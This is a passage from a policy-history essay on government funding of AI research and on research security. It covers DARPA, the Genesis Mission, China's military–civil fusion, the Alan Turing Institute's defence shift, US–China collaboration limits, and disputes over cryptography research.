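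An amendment meant to reduce military influence on universities had probably helped to make AI research more military in purpose. Strategic Computing, an AI programme that the Pentagon began in 1983, went further in the same direction. DARPA planned to spend $1 billion over ten years, about 60% of it in industry, and named three products it wanted: an assistant for fighter pilots, a driverless land vehicle and a system for managing naval air battles. Federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the applied share grew from 58% to 69%. The Defense Department supplied about 84% of the funding in both years.

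Campus protesters mainly objected to secret weapons work. In November 1969 they marched on MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which was designing the guidance system for Poseidon, a submarine-launched nuclear missile. MIT made the laboratory independent in 1973 but kept Lincoln Laboratory, which also did secret defence research. At Stanford, students occupied an electronics laboratory for nine days in April 1969. The university ended secret research on campus and gave up control of the Stanford Research Institute the next year. In August 1970, four men bombed a University of Wisconsin building that housed an army mathematics centre, killing a physicist who did not work for the centre.

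These separations moved secret work off campus without stopping it. The Instrumentation Laboratory, now called Draper, still designs missile guidance. The AI laboratories published most of their work, so rules against secrecy had little effect on them.

### Whether military money shaped the questions

The historian Stuart Leslie argued in *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), a study of MIT and Stanford, that military money paid for research scientists already wanted to do and also influenced which problems they considered important, what they taught and where their students went to work. Departments of electronics and aeronautics grew up around radar and missiles, and he thought the civilian economy suffered as a result.

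In the National Research Council's account of AI in the 1960s, McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their laboratories' work as essentially free of immediate applications for the first 10 to 15 years. Newell recalled that ARPA had let them build up the field "in whatever fashion we thought best".

Newell's testimony is good evidence of how ARPA treated the people it chose, but it reveals little about what ARPA left out. The council's history draws on published accounts and interviews with several leaders of AI centres, so it would probably omit scientists whose interests never attracted ARPA's money. Leslie's argument is also incomplete, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have studied with civilian funding.

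ARPA's tighter funding terms after 1969 partly test whether military money influenced the questions researchers studied. Robotics shrank and applied work grew under the new terms, which supports Leslie's account for the 1970s and 1980s. For the 1960s both accounts can be true, since ARPA chose the field and the laboratories, which then chose their own problems.

American researchers could apply to more than one funder. The National Research Council describes computing research as funded by several agencies, each with its own history, rather than under a single plan. AI researchers had less choice, because most of the money for AI came from the Defense Department.

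Soviet researchers had even less choice. The state put most research into institutes of the Academy of Sciences and the industrial ministries, and left universities mainly to teach. In the early 1950s Soviet newspapers attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, as a capitalist pseudoscience, while the armed forces went on using computers. Even so, Soviet scientists did some work with no obvious military use. One group wrote a chess program at a Moscow physics institute that had begun as part of the nuclear programme. The program beat McCarthy's by three games to one in 1966–1967. The group's head, Alexander Kronrod, lost his post after signing a 1968 letter defending a dissident mathematician.

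### The United States and the Genesis Mission

The Pentagon still pays for AI research at universities. In 2018 DARPA announced more than $2 billion for new and existing AI programmes. Since 2019 the Air Force has spent about $15 million a year on a joint AI programme with MIT, where its staff work beside academics. But the Pentagon now supplies less than a tenth of the money American universities spend on research.

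The US Department of Energy, which owns 17 national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, runs the largest current effort to direct scientists towards AI. In November 2025 Trump ordered it to begin the Genesis Mission, which the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its declared aim, to double the productivity of American science within a decade, is much broader than building a bomb.

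The order uses nearly every tie in the table above. The department must build a platform that combines supercomputers, government data and AI models, and must make agreements with companies and universities to use it. Fellowships will place people in the national laboratories. Outside users must pass vetting and follow rules on classified information, privacy and exports. The government also sets the agenda, and in February 2026 the department published a list of 26 scientific challenges, as Zhang reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, contrasts the list with the Manhattan Project, which had one goal. Its summary of the list includes "more and better nuclear weapons", cheaper nuclear power and better predictions of water supply.

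Universities lead 168 of the first 278 Genesis Mission projects, national laboratories lead 87 and companies lead 19, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announces a further $159 million for 12 larger projects. MIT leads one on particle physics, and the University of California has two, on RNA and on geothermal energy. Most of the 12 have no direct military purpose, though one will design microchips for space and high radiation, which could also be used in weapons. On the same day, the department announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

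It is hard to tell how much of the Genesis money is new. The department announced its first $320 million in December 2025, for a scientific computing cloud and groups building AI models (FedScoop). By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). But IFP found that most of the department's early awards came out of its regular budget, often for work already under way. The administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing in fiscal 2027, and the House signalled it would not agree.

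If agencies are renaming existing projects, the $5 billion is a better measure of how much of American science Genesis covers than of how much it adds. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has denied that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should not replace the work of other science agencies.

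### China: military–civil fusion and the Seven Sons

Military–civil fusion is the Chinese policy of joining civilian and military research so that each can use the other's results, equipment and people. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the party set up a commission under him to direct it. China's 2017 AI plan called for more sharing between military and civilian researchers. Officials have used the phrase much less since about 2021, probably because it had become a reason for American sanctions, but the government still pursues the aim under other names.

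The policy is most firmly based in seven universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence". Two are in Beijing, two in Harbin, two in Nanjing and one in Xi'an. They answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the arms industry, whereas most leading Chinese universities answer to the Ministry of Education. Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated in 2019 that the seven spent at least half of their research budgets on defence. Each year more than 10,000 of their graduates, just under 30% of those who found jobs, went into defence research and industry. The United States has nothing quite like this. MIT, for example, runs a defence laboratory but does not answer to the Pentagon.

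Not every Chinese university is as close to the military as the Seven Sons. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two American analysts of the Chinese military, argued in 2021 that China needed a fusion policy because its civilian and military sectors were so separate, and that the policy described a goal more than an achievement. The armed forces seem to have bought from a wider range of suppliers since then. Researchers at CSET examined 2,857 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and research institutes won the most, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership.

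State-backed institutes connect universities with these companies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government. In 2021 it presented WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, then among the largest in the world. Some of the Tsinghua University researchers who worked on it also worked at Zhipu, a company that grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, another state institute, worked with Huawei to train a language model on Huawei's chips. These institutes were useful early on, when few Chinese companies were willing to pay for very large models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have since overtaken the institutes.

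China does not publish a total for state spending on AI research. Its public and private spending on all research was about 3.6 trillion yuan (roughly $500 billion) in 2024. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* puts this at 2.68% of GDP, compared with about 3.45% in the United States. It also reports that China now produces 27% of the world's scientific articles, more than any other country.

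### Britain and the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute in London was founded in 2015 as a national centre for data science and is legally an independent charity. A minister told the House of Lords in May 2025 that six universities had set it up and that it now had about 65 university partners (Parallel Parliament, *Science and Innovation*, 2025). He said the government was giving it £20 million a year in core funding from 2024 to 2029 (Westminster Brief, *Science and Innovation*).

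In July 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Alan Turing Institute to put defence and national security at the centre of its work. Employees alleged that he had threatened to withdraw its funding if it did not, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). The institute's leaders publicly agreed on August 15. They called it "our duty" to help protect the country (quoted in The Stack) and announced a working group with government officials. They also promised to continue work on health and the environment, which had been among the institute's main subjects.

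The policy continued after the people who had agreed on it left their posts. The institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in early September, and Kyle lost the technology post in a reshuffle the same month. In October the institute launched a new programme and appointed Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore in the Royal Air Force, to review how it could support the government's defence aims (Claridge's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (2025)).

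UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research money, went further in April 2026. Its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommends a single mission for the institute, "with national resilience, security and defence at its core". The review praises the institute's science but finds its value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI asked for a new plan by September. On November 30, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers saw "positive progress".

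Critics said the Alan Turing Institute's shift to defence would undermine Britain's hopes of becoming an AI power, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). The government had a reasonable case for some reform, since a 2023 review had found that the institute was spreading itself too thinly, and a narrower mission was an obvious remedy. But the review's finding did not require a focus on defence. Ministers chose that focus, and the institute, an independent charity, accepted it to keep £20 million a year in funding.

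Other British AI funding is also going mainly to security. A plan of October 2026 lists £621 million for AI and related work, of which £415 million is for four security programmes (EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026)). The government will pay £100 million for a new national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources. The two sums may not be comparable, since companies can value access to their models at the prices they set themselves.

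### Companies as the new partner

The main difference from the Cold War is that governments must now get the best AI tools for their scientists from companies, as the companies' role in the biosecurity laboratory illustrates. In 1965 ARPA could give Stanford some of the best computers available for AI. Today companies own most of the world's AI compute and build nearly all the leading models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are among the companies that have signed agreements with the US Department of Energy under the Genesis Mission. IFP says the department expects members of the Genesis consortium to contribute computing power, AI services or expertise in return for access to government data and laboratories. By July 2026 the consortium had 40 partners and $800 million in commitments, according to *The Genesis Mission*, a summary by the consultancy Everglade. A university that wins an award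 may therefore use a company's model on a government computer. Britain has accepted that it cannot match the large companies' spending. In June 2026 it gave £60 million to laboratories at Oxford and University College London for research that needs less money and compute (Saran's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (2026)).

Universities still train most of the people who work on AI. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work, so Chinese universities had trained them. Universities also produce methods that companies adopt. In 2022, Stanford researchers published FlashAttention, a way of running language models faster on the same chips, and developers around the world now use it.

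Universities and public laboratories also do work that takes too long for most companies. ARPA began paying for speech recognition research at several laboratories in 1971 and cancelled the programme after five years, amid a dispute over the test results. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on it as students at Carnegie Mellon, later founded a company, which in 1997 began selling software that took dictation at normal speaking speed. Public laboratories can collect data over decades. Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

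### Whether state computing gives governments more hold

Suppose access to a state computer is worth *V* to a laboratory, its best alternative is worth *A*, and the state's conditions cost it *C*. The laboratory should accept as long as

*C* < *V* − *A*.

If the computer is worth $2 million a year to a laboratory and the alternative is worth $1.5 million, the laboratory will accept conditions that cost it up to $500,000. If the value of the alternative falls to $500,000, it will accept conditions that cost it up to $1.5 million. A government can therefore increase its hold by cutting other research money, without spending more on computers. The Trump administration's proposed 7% cut to the Department of Energy's science office for fiscal 2026, reported by AIP, could have had this effect whether or not anyone intended it. The department can also easily replace a laboratory that objects to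 its terms, because the first 278 awards drew more than 5,000 applications, according to Everglade.

Laboratories have better alternatives than they had in 1965, when few organisations owned a suitable computer. They can rent chips from a cloud company or study an open-weight model such as Kimi without asking permission from its maker or their own government. Adapting or testing an existing model takes far less compute than training a large one from scratch.

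The recent cases suggest that governments have more influence over universities and laboratories through funding in general than through computing. The Turing Institute changed direction under pressure over its core funding. In August 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) warned 30 universities that certain foreign partnerships could cost them federal funding (Times Higher Education, *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*, 2026). Courts can limit such pressure. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university refused its demands over hiring and admissions. A federal judge ruled the freeze illegal that September, and Harvard now leads one of the 12 large Genesis projects.

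Providing computing gives a government two powers that awarding a grant does not. The operator of a computer can see who is using it and can close an account within minutes, while a university that loses a grant usually has time to appeal or look for other money. A Chinese laboratory that lost access to a state computer could turn to a company such as Alibaba, but the government has more ways of telling Alibaba whom to serve.

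## Security limits on research and their effects

Governments that depend on scientists for AI also try to stop rivals from using their work. "Research security" usually refers to rules meant to keep foreign states from exploiting research for military or other strategic ends. The basic American rule dates from the last years of the Cold War and leaves most university research open. Since 2018 the United States has restricted much of what surrounds that research, and China has added its own limits.

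### The rule of 1985

In 1976 a Pentagon panel led by Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, argued that the Soviet Union gained more from American know-how than from American goods. Officials then began to worry about universities and scientific meetings. In August 1982, after objections from the Defense Department, scientists withdrew about 100 papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego.

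A National Academies panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, reported the same year. It accepted that the Soviet Union was getting a great deal of American technology, but found that most of it came through spying and trade and very little through universities. It recommended leaving university research open unless a technology met all four of these conditions:

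| The Corson panel's condition | Does AI meet it in 2026? |
|---|---|
| It is developing fast, and the step from science to use is short | Yes |
| It has direct military uses, or is dual-use and concerns production methods | Often |
| It would soon give the rival a significant military benefit | Sometimes |
| The United States is the only source, or other sources guard it as well | Rarely |

The last condition is the hardest for AI to meet because Chinese laboratories do much of the same research and publish it. An unpublished training method at a leading American company might meet all four conditions, but companies already keep such methods secret.

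President Reagan made openness official policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, issued by the White House as *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. To control federally funded research of this kind, the government has to classify it, and unclassified work stays open unless a statute restricts it. In an editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, Physics Today welcomed the directive as a milestone.

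NSDD-189 is still in force, according to *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. But it mainly protects the conduct and reporting of research, and later governments have restricted other things, such as who may do the work, with which partners and with whose money.

US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Such a "deemed export" may need a licence. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, partly for letting a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work on an Air Force project on plasma devices for drones.

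Fundamental research is exempt from these rules only if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for security or commercial reasons. A professor who plans to publish a new way of training AI models can teach it to a Chinese student without a licence. The professor might need a licence if a sponsor had the right to block publication.

### From prosecutions to blacklists

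The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. Many of its cases against academics instead concerned undisclosed Chinese jobs or grants. In a 2021 database, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act.

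About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial by then. That figure understates the strength of the cases, since some were still open and some defendants were in China. But several prosecutions of professors failed. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department closed the programme in February 2022. It denied that prosecutors had been biased but accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had made people think they were.

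In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had ties to institutions that support China's military–civil fusion policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that this could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 postgraduates a year. The government has not published a full list of the institutions, so applicants may not know whether the ban applies to them. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", but three months later Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students were welcome.

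Universities also have to enforce security rules themselves. In its last week in office, the first Trump administration issued a memorandum, NSPM-33, that required more disclosure from federally funded scientists, and the Biden administration carried it out. Large recipients of federal money must now run research-security programmes. Mayer Brown warns that a university that breaks the terms of its grants can face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. This risk gives university lawyers a reason to set stricter limits than the rules require.

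Some limits apply to listed institutions. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, includes Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons. In 2020 its students lost access to MATLAB, an American program that engineers use for calculations. The Pentagon keeps another list, under Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law. According to Times Higher Education, it had 130 institutions in August 2026, 88 of them in mainland China. That month the Pentagon warned 30 American universities and gave them two weeks to review their ties with these institutions. It had recently added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading general universities, so the list now includes much more than the schools that mainly serve the arms industry.

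### The White House proposal of May 2026

The broadest limit is still a proposal. On May 29, 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies proposed new rules for federal grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The rules would bar scientists from spending grant money on work with countries that the government considers adversaries or that are subject to certain security restrictions, unless a political appointee made an exception. The law firm Dorsey notes that the ban would cover travel and technical help as well as research, and would extend to entities that a covered country owns or controls. That could include most Chinese universities, which are public.

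OMB cited the Wolf Amendment, which has kept NASA from funding bilateral work with China since 2011. Zhang (2026) explains in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* that OMB's proposed ban would be wider because it would also cover multinational projects. One Chinese member could force an American group out of a consortium. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official who now works for the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, told Zhang that the wording might even cover allies, since the Biden administration had put chip restrictions on 17 European Union countries.

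The proposal could also undo the exemption from export controls for fundamental research. Researchers lose that exemption when they accept restrictions for security reasons, and a grant's ban on foreign partners might count as such a restriction. Stand Up for Science argues that federally funded research would then become subject to export licensing. If that is right, this spending rule would narrow NSDD-189 without repealing it.

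Nearly 500,000 people and groups commented on the proposal. *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (Zhu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that The Washington Post read 50,000 of the comments and found at least 88% opposed. People who comment on rules tend to dislike them, so the percentage doesn't represent public opinion. Steven Kivelson, a physicist at Stanford, told Zhu that Chinese laboratories lead in making and measuring many of the quantum materials he studies, so the rule would end his direct contact with the best experimenters.

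Congress has blocked the rule until December 11 through a stopgap funding law, which the Senate passed 90 to 6 and Trump signed on September 2 (Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026)). As of December 7, OMB had not issued a final version and congressional negotiators had not agreed on whether to renew the block, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*. If the block lapses, OMB can publish the final rule but would normally have to wait 30 days before applying it.

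The stopgap funding bill only partly blocks OMB's proposed grantmaking rule. Experts told Zhang (2026), in *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill*, that OMB's staff could probably keep drafting the rule. By November, some agencies had also begun to copy parts of the proposal into their own grant terms, including limits on foreign collaboration, according to Ngun (2026), in *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026*.

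### Chinese limits on data and travel

China restricts scientific exchange mainly by controlling data. Since 2018, publicly funded scientists have had to deposit the data behind a paper with the state before publishing in a foreign journal. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies and institutes to get official approval before sending "important" data abroad. A 2023 revision extended the counter-espionage law to documents and data that bear on national security but did not define them closely, so foreign researchers cannot easily tell which interviews or datasets might break the law.

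In April 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, cut off many foreign universities' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks, including CSET, had alarmed officials by using open Chinese sources to study military–civil fusion. CSET's later work on procurement notices shows that Beijing closed only some of those sources.

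Chinese officials have also limited the movement of AI specialists. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing they might reveal secrets or be detained. The Information reported the same month that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company held their passports. China publishes no figures on such restrictions, so their scale is much harder to judge than that of American visa refusals.

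### What happened to joint research

The largest study of the effects is *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which receives money from Australia's defence department. It covers more than seven million papers on 74 technologies, including AI, from 2005 to 2024. Joint work between the United States and China peaked in 2019 and then fell. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and now take part in slightly more than a quarter.

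They also measured collaboration relative to the size of each country's research. If *C* is the amount of joint work, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two countries' total outputs, the intensity of collaboration is

*I* = *C* / √(*R*₁*R*₂).

By this measure the two countries are almost back at their 2005 level. Part of the drop comes from the growth in China's output. If China doubled its output while American output and joint work stayed the same, the intensity would fall by 29%. China's share of the world's papers in these fields rose from 13% to nearly 40%. The fall in joint work itself since 2019 is therefore better evidence of separation than the fall in intensity.

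ASPI attributes the fall in joint American and Chinese research to security policies, above all the China Initiative. But the fall may have followed the policies too closely for them to fully explain it, because research often takes a year or more to be published. Two changes in 2020 may also have reduced joint research. The pandemic closed China's borders, and the Chinese government told universities to stop rewarding staff simply for publishing in international journals. But China's joint research with Italy kept growing, so a general Chinese withdrawal cannot explain the American fall. Grants give more direct evidence. Australia's main research council cut its funding for projects with partners in China from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024, and Britain's fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022.

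Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon, Raviv Murciano-Goroff and Jiusi Xiao used a method better suited to finding causes, called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group that the tensions should have affected less. They applied it to publication records and more than 800,000 résumés of science and engineering graduates. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to take a doctorate in the United States, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

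The method works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the tensions. Better universities in China could have drawn Chinese students home and produced a similar result. But the students became more likely to choose other English-speaking countries, such as Canada and Australia, which suggests something about the United States put them off. The data stop before the pandemic. The study cannot show whether prosecutions, visas, tariffs or public hostility mattered most, because they all came within about three years.

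Scientists in China cited American work less but published as much as before, while ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2% to 6% less productive. A survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, helps explain the drop in productivity. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, but the results are consistent with the résumé study.

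In a 2024 study of AI research, Bedoor AlShebli, Shahan Ali Memon, James Evans and Talal Rahwan analysed more than five million papers by over 350,000 scientists. Most AI scientists who moved to China came from the United States, and most who moved to the United States came from China. Joint American–Chinese papers had more impact than similar papers that only one of the two countries had worked on. This does not prove that collaboration improved the papers, since strong scientists find it easier to attract strong partners abroad. The team also did not test any security rule, so the results describe what such rules put at risk but do not measure the harm they have done.

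American and Chinese research may have separated later in AI than in other fields. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2023 found about four times as many joint American–Chinese AI papers in 2021 as in 2010. The number grew only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest growth of the period, but it was still rising two years after the peak ASPI found for all 74 technologies.

### The case for limits and "smart openness"

The security concern has a factual basis. Alex Joske reported in 2018 that the Chinese military had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007, and that some of them hid where they worked. In 2024 investigators for the House committee on China found about 8,800 papers that Pentagon-funded researchers wrote with Chinese co-authors. Over 2,000 of these had co-authors from China's defence research and industry. A second investigation, in December 2025, found about 4,300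 such papers from a two-year period with Department of Energy funding, roughly half of which had a link to Chinese defence.

Mayer Brown describes the case of a Stanford professor who also held a post at a high-pressure research centre in China. The centre belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. The professor acknowledged Energy Department support on about 58 papers, 31 of which were with the centre. In February 2026, two committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about the professor's work, but their allegations are not court findings.

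Anyone can read a published paper, so the number of papers is a better measure of contact between researchers than of harm. The skill people gain by working together, such as knowing which experiments fail, is harder to replace. A researcher who takes that skill back to a weapons laboratory may help it more than the paper does. But American scientists also learn from this contact, and the committee's investigators counted only one side of the exchange.

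Caroline Wagner and Denis Simon, who study Chinese science, accept that some fields need protection but think the current rules leave scientists unsure what is allowed. In *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (2026), they propose sorting fields by the kind of harm, its likelihood and its consequences. A field is green, and fully open, if all three are low, yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two are high or the consequences could be catastrophic. Scientific societies would help set the boundaries between these categories, and scientists would register their yellow projects.

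Narrow rules work better because, when harmful projects are rare, a broad review can flag far more harmless projects than harmful ones. Suppose one joint project in 1,000 is harmful, and a review catches 90% of harmful projects but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 projects, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged projects would be harmful. If the same review covered only partners where one project in ten was harmful, two-thirds of the flagged projects would be harmful. The percentages are invented, but the comparison gives a reason to look closely at nuclear weapons institutes and leave most chemistry departments alone.

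"Smart openness" fits AI badly. Wagner and Simon take their red category largely from existing government lists of critical technologies, and AI is on both the White House list and the Pentagon's shorter one. Taken literally, their scheme would limit AI research to Americans, which is stricter than present practice. To avoid that, they would have to divide the field, perhaps putting the theory of learning in green and autonomous weapons in red.

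The tiered scheme calls for American scientists to work with China in fields where China leads, but in one passage it reserves yellow-tier fields for allies. Because yellow-tier research would be unclassified but restricted, it would also depart from NSDD-189 and could lose its exemption from export licensing. The scheme still improves on the OMB proposal, which doesn't distinguish between studying earthquakes and studying missiles with a Chinese university.

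### Two disputes over cryptography

Cryptography, the science of codes, has twice tested how open research can be. The National Security Agency (NSA) both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. After that, the NSA no longer dominated American research on codes.

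*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to the Corson report, describes the conflict that followed. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the organisers of a symposium that presenting papers on codes might break arms export law. They went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that university lawyers could defend them. A Senate committee later found that the employee had acted on his own. The government did use its formal powers against George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. After he applied to patent an encryption device, it imposed a secrecy order that carried a possible two-year prison sentence. It withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

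In 1980 the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, objected to public grants for Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA code, but the National Science Foundation funded both. A group of academics and the NSA's lawyer then agreed on a trial in which authors could send their papers to the agency and a journal at the same time. Taking part was voluntary, and authors could ignore the agency's objections. Davida was the only member of the group to dissent, because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors.

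By 1989 the National Security Agency said it approved about 93% of the papers it saw (*Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). That year a programmer named John Gilmore distributed a Xerox researcher's paper over a computer network against the agency's wishes, and he was not charged. Public codes later protected online banking and shopping. According to *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), Bobby Inman, a former director of the agency, later thought he should have worried less and asked how soon the new codes would be ready for use.

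The second dispute began in private in 2026. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. It was unclear whether all the laboratories had paused. On December 8, the NSA said that it was not slowing AI and disputed the reports that a pause had been requested (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

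| | Around 1980 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the research | A few dozen academics | At least three AI companies |
| What they found | New ways to protect messages | Weaknesses in codes already in use |
| How a rival could learn of it | Read a journal | Steal the work, or repeat it |
| What officials reportedly wanted | Review before publication | A pause in the research itself |
| Result | Nearly all papers appeared | The companies withheld their methods |

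The NSA has a stronger case for restricting research now than it did in 1980. Back then it wanted to keep reading other countries' messages, but the new codes would also have protected Americans. A published method for breaking codes in use would endanger Americans until they replaced those codes. In 1982 Wallerstein recorded the agency's fear that a "blockbuster" paper would slip past its reviewers. Companies have now made something like the discovery the agency feared, but they had their own reasons not to publish it.

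Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can confine mathematics to one country (Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption, but the evidence supports her. Two companies found weaknesses independently, just as British government mathematicians had secretly invented public-key codes before Diffie and Hellman published theirs. If Chinese laboratories are three to eight months behind, a pause in research would protect the codes for only about that long, and less if they used more computing power. Even a few months could help, since Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to safer codes by mid-2027, but a company that stopped looking for weaknesses would not know which codes to replace first.

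### Result of the rivalry, or cause

The rivalry led to the research limits. The China Initiative started a year after the United States named China a strategic competitor and several months after the first tariffs of the trade war. AI was one concern among many, and most of the rules apply equally to biology and materials science. The possible pause in cryptography is different because it was a response to something AI had just done.

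Limits can also strengthen the rival they are meant to weaken. In 1950, during the Red Scare, US officials revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. They kept him in the country for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist whom a jury convicted in 2021 of lying about his Chinese ties, now runs a laboratory in Shenzhen. Such cases are rare, but the résumé study found the same pressure among thousands of younger scientists.

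The two governments' rules also reinforce each other. Americans used open Chinese sources to argue for tighter controls, Beijing closed some of those sources, and American officials could then cite Chinese secrecy as a further reason for caution. Zhu quotes the Quincy Institute's warning that the OMB proposal would leave Americans knowing less about Chinese science and harm national security in the long run.

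Still, joint research has not prevented hostility by itself. Research between the United States and China grew from 2005 to 2019, while their relations worsened over the South China Sea, trade and Taiwan. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an exchange agreement in 1958, and about 50,000 Soviet citizens visited the United States under such programmes over the next 30 years. American universities had about 266,000 Chinese students in 2024–25 alone. If contact between scientists prevented hostility, the United States and China should be on far better terms than the United States and the Soviet Union were.

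The stronger argument that limits worsen the rivalry is that they leave governments knowing less about each other's research. A scientist who has worked in a foreign laboratory can often tell whether a claimed breakthrough is plausible, and whether the people there are working on weapons or translation software. Governments that lose such contacts have to rely more on spies, satellites and company announcements. They may then race against an exaggerated threat, as the United States did when it overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb in the Second World War.
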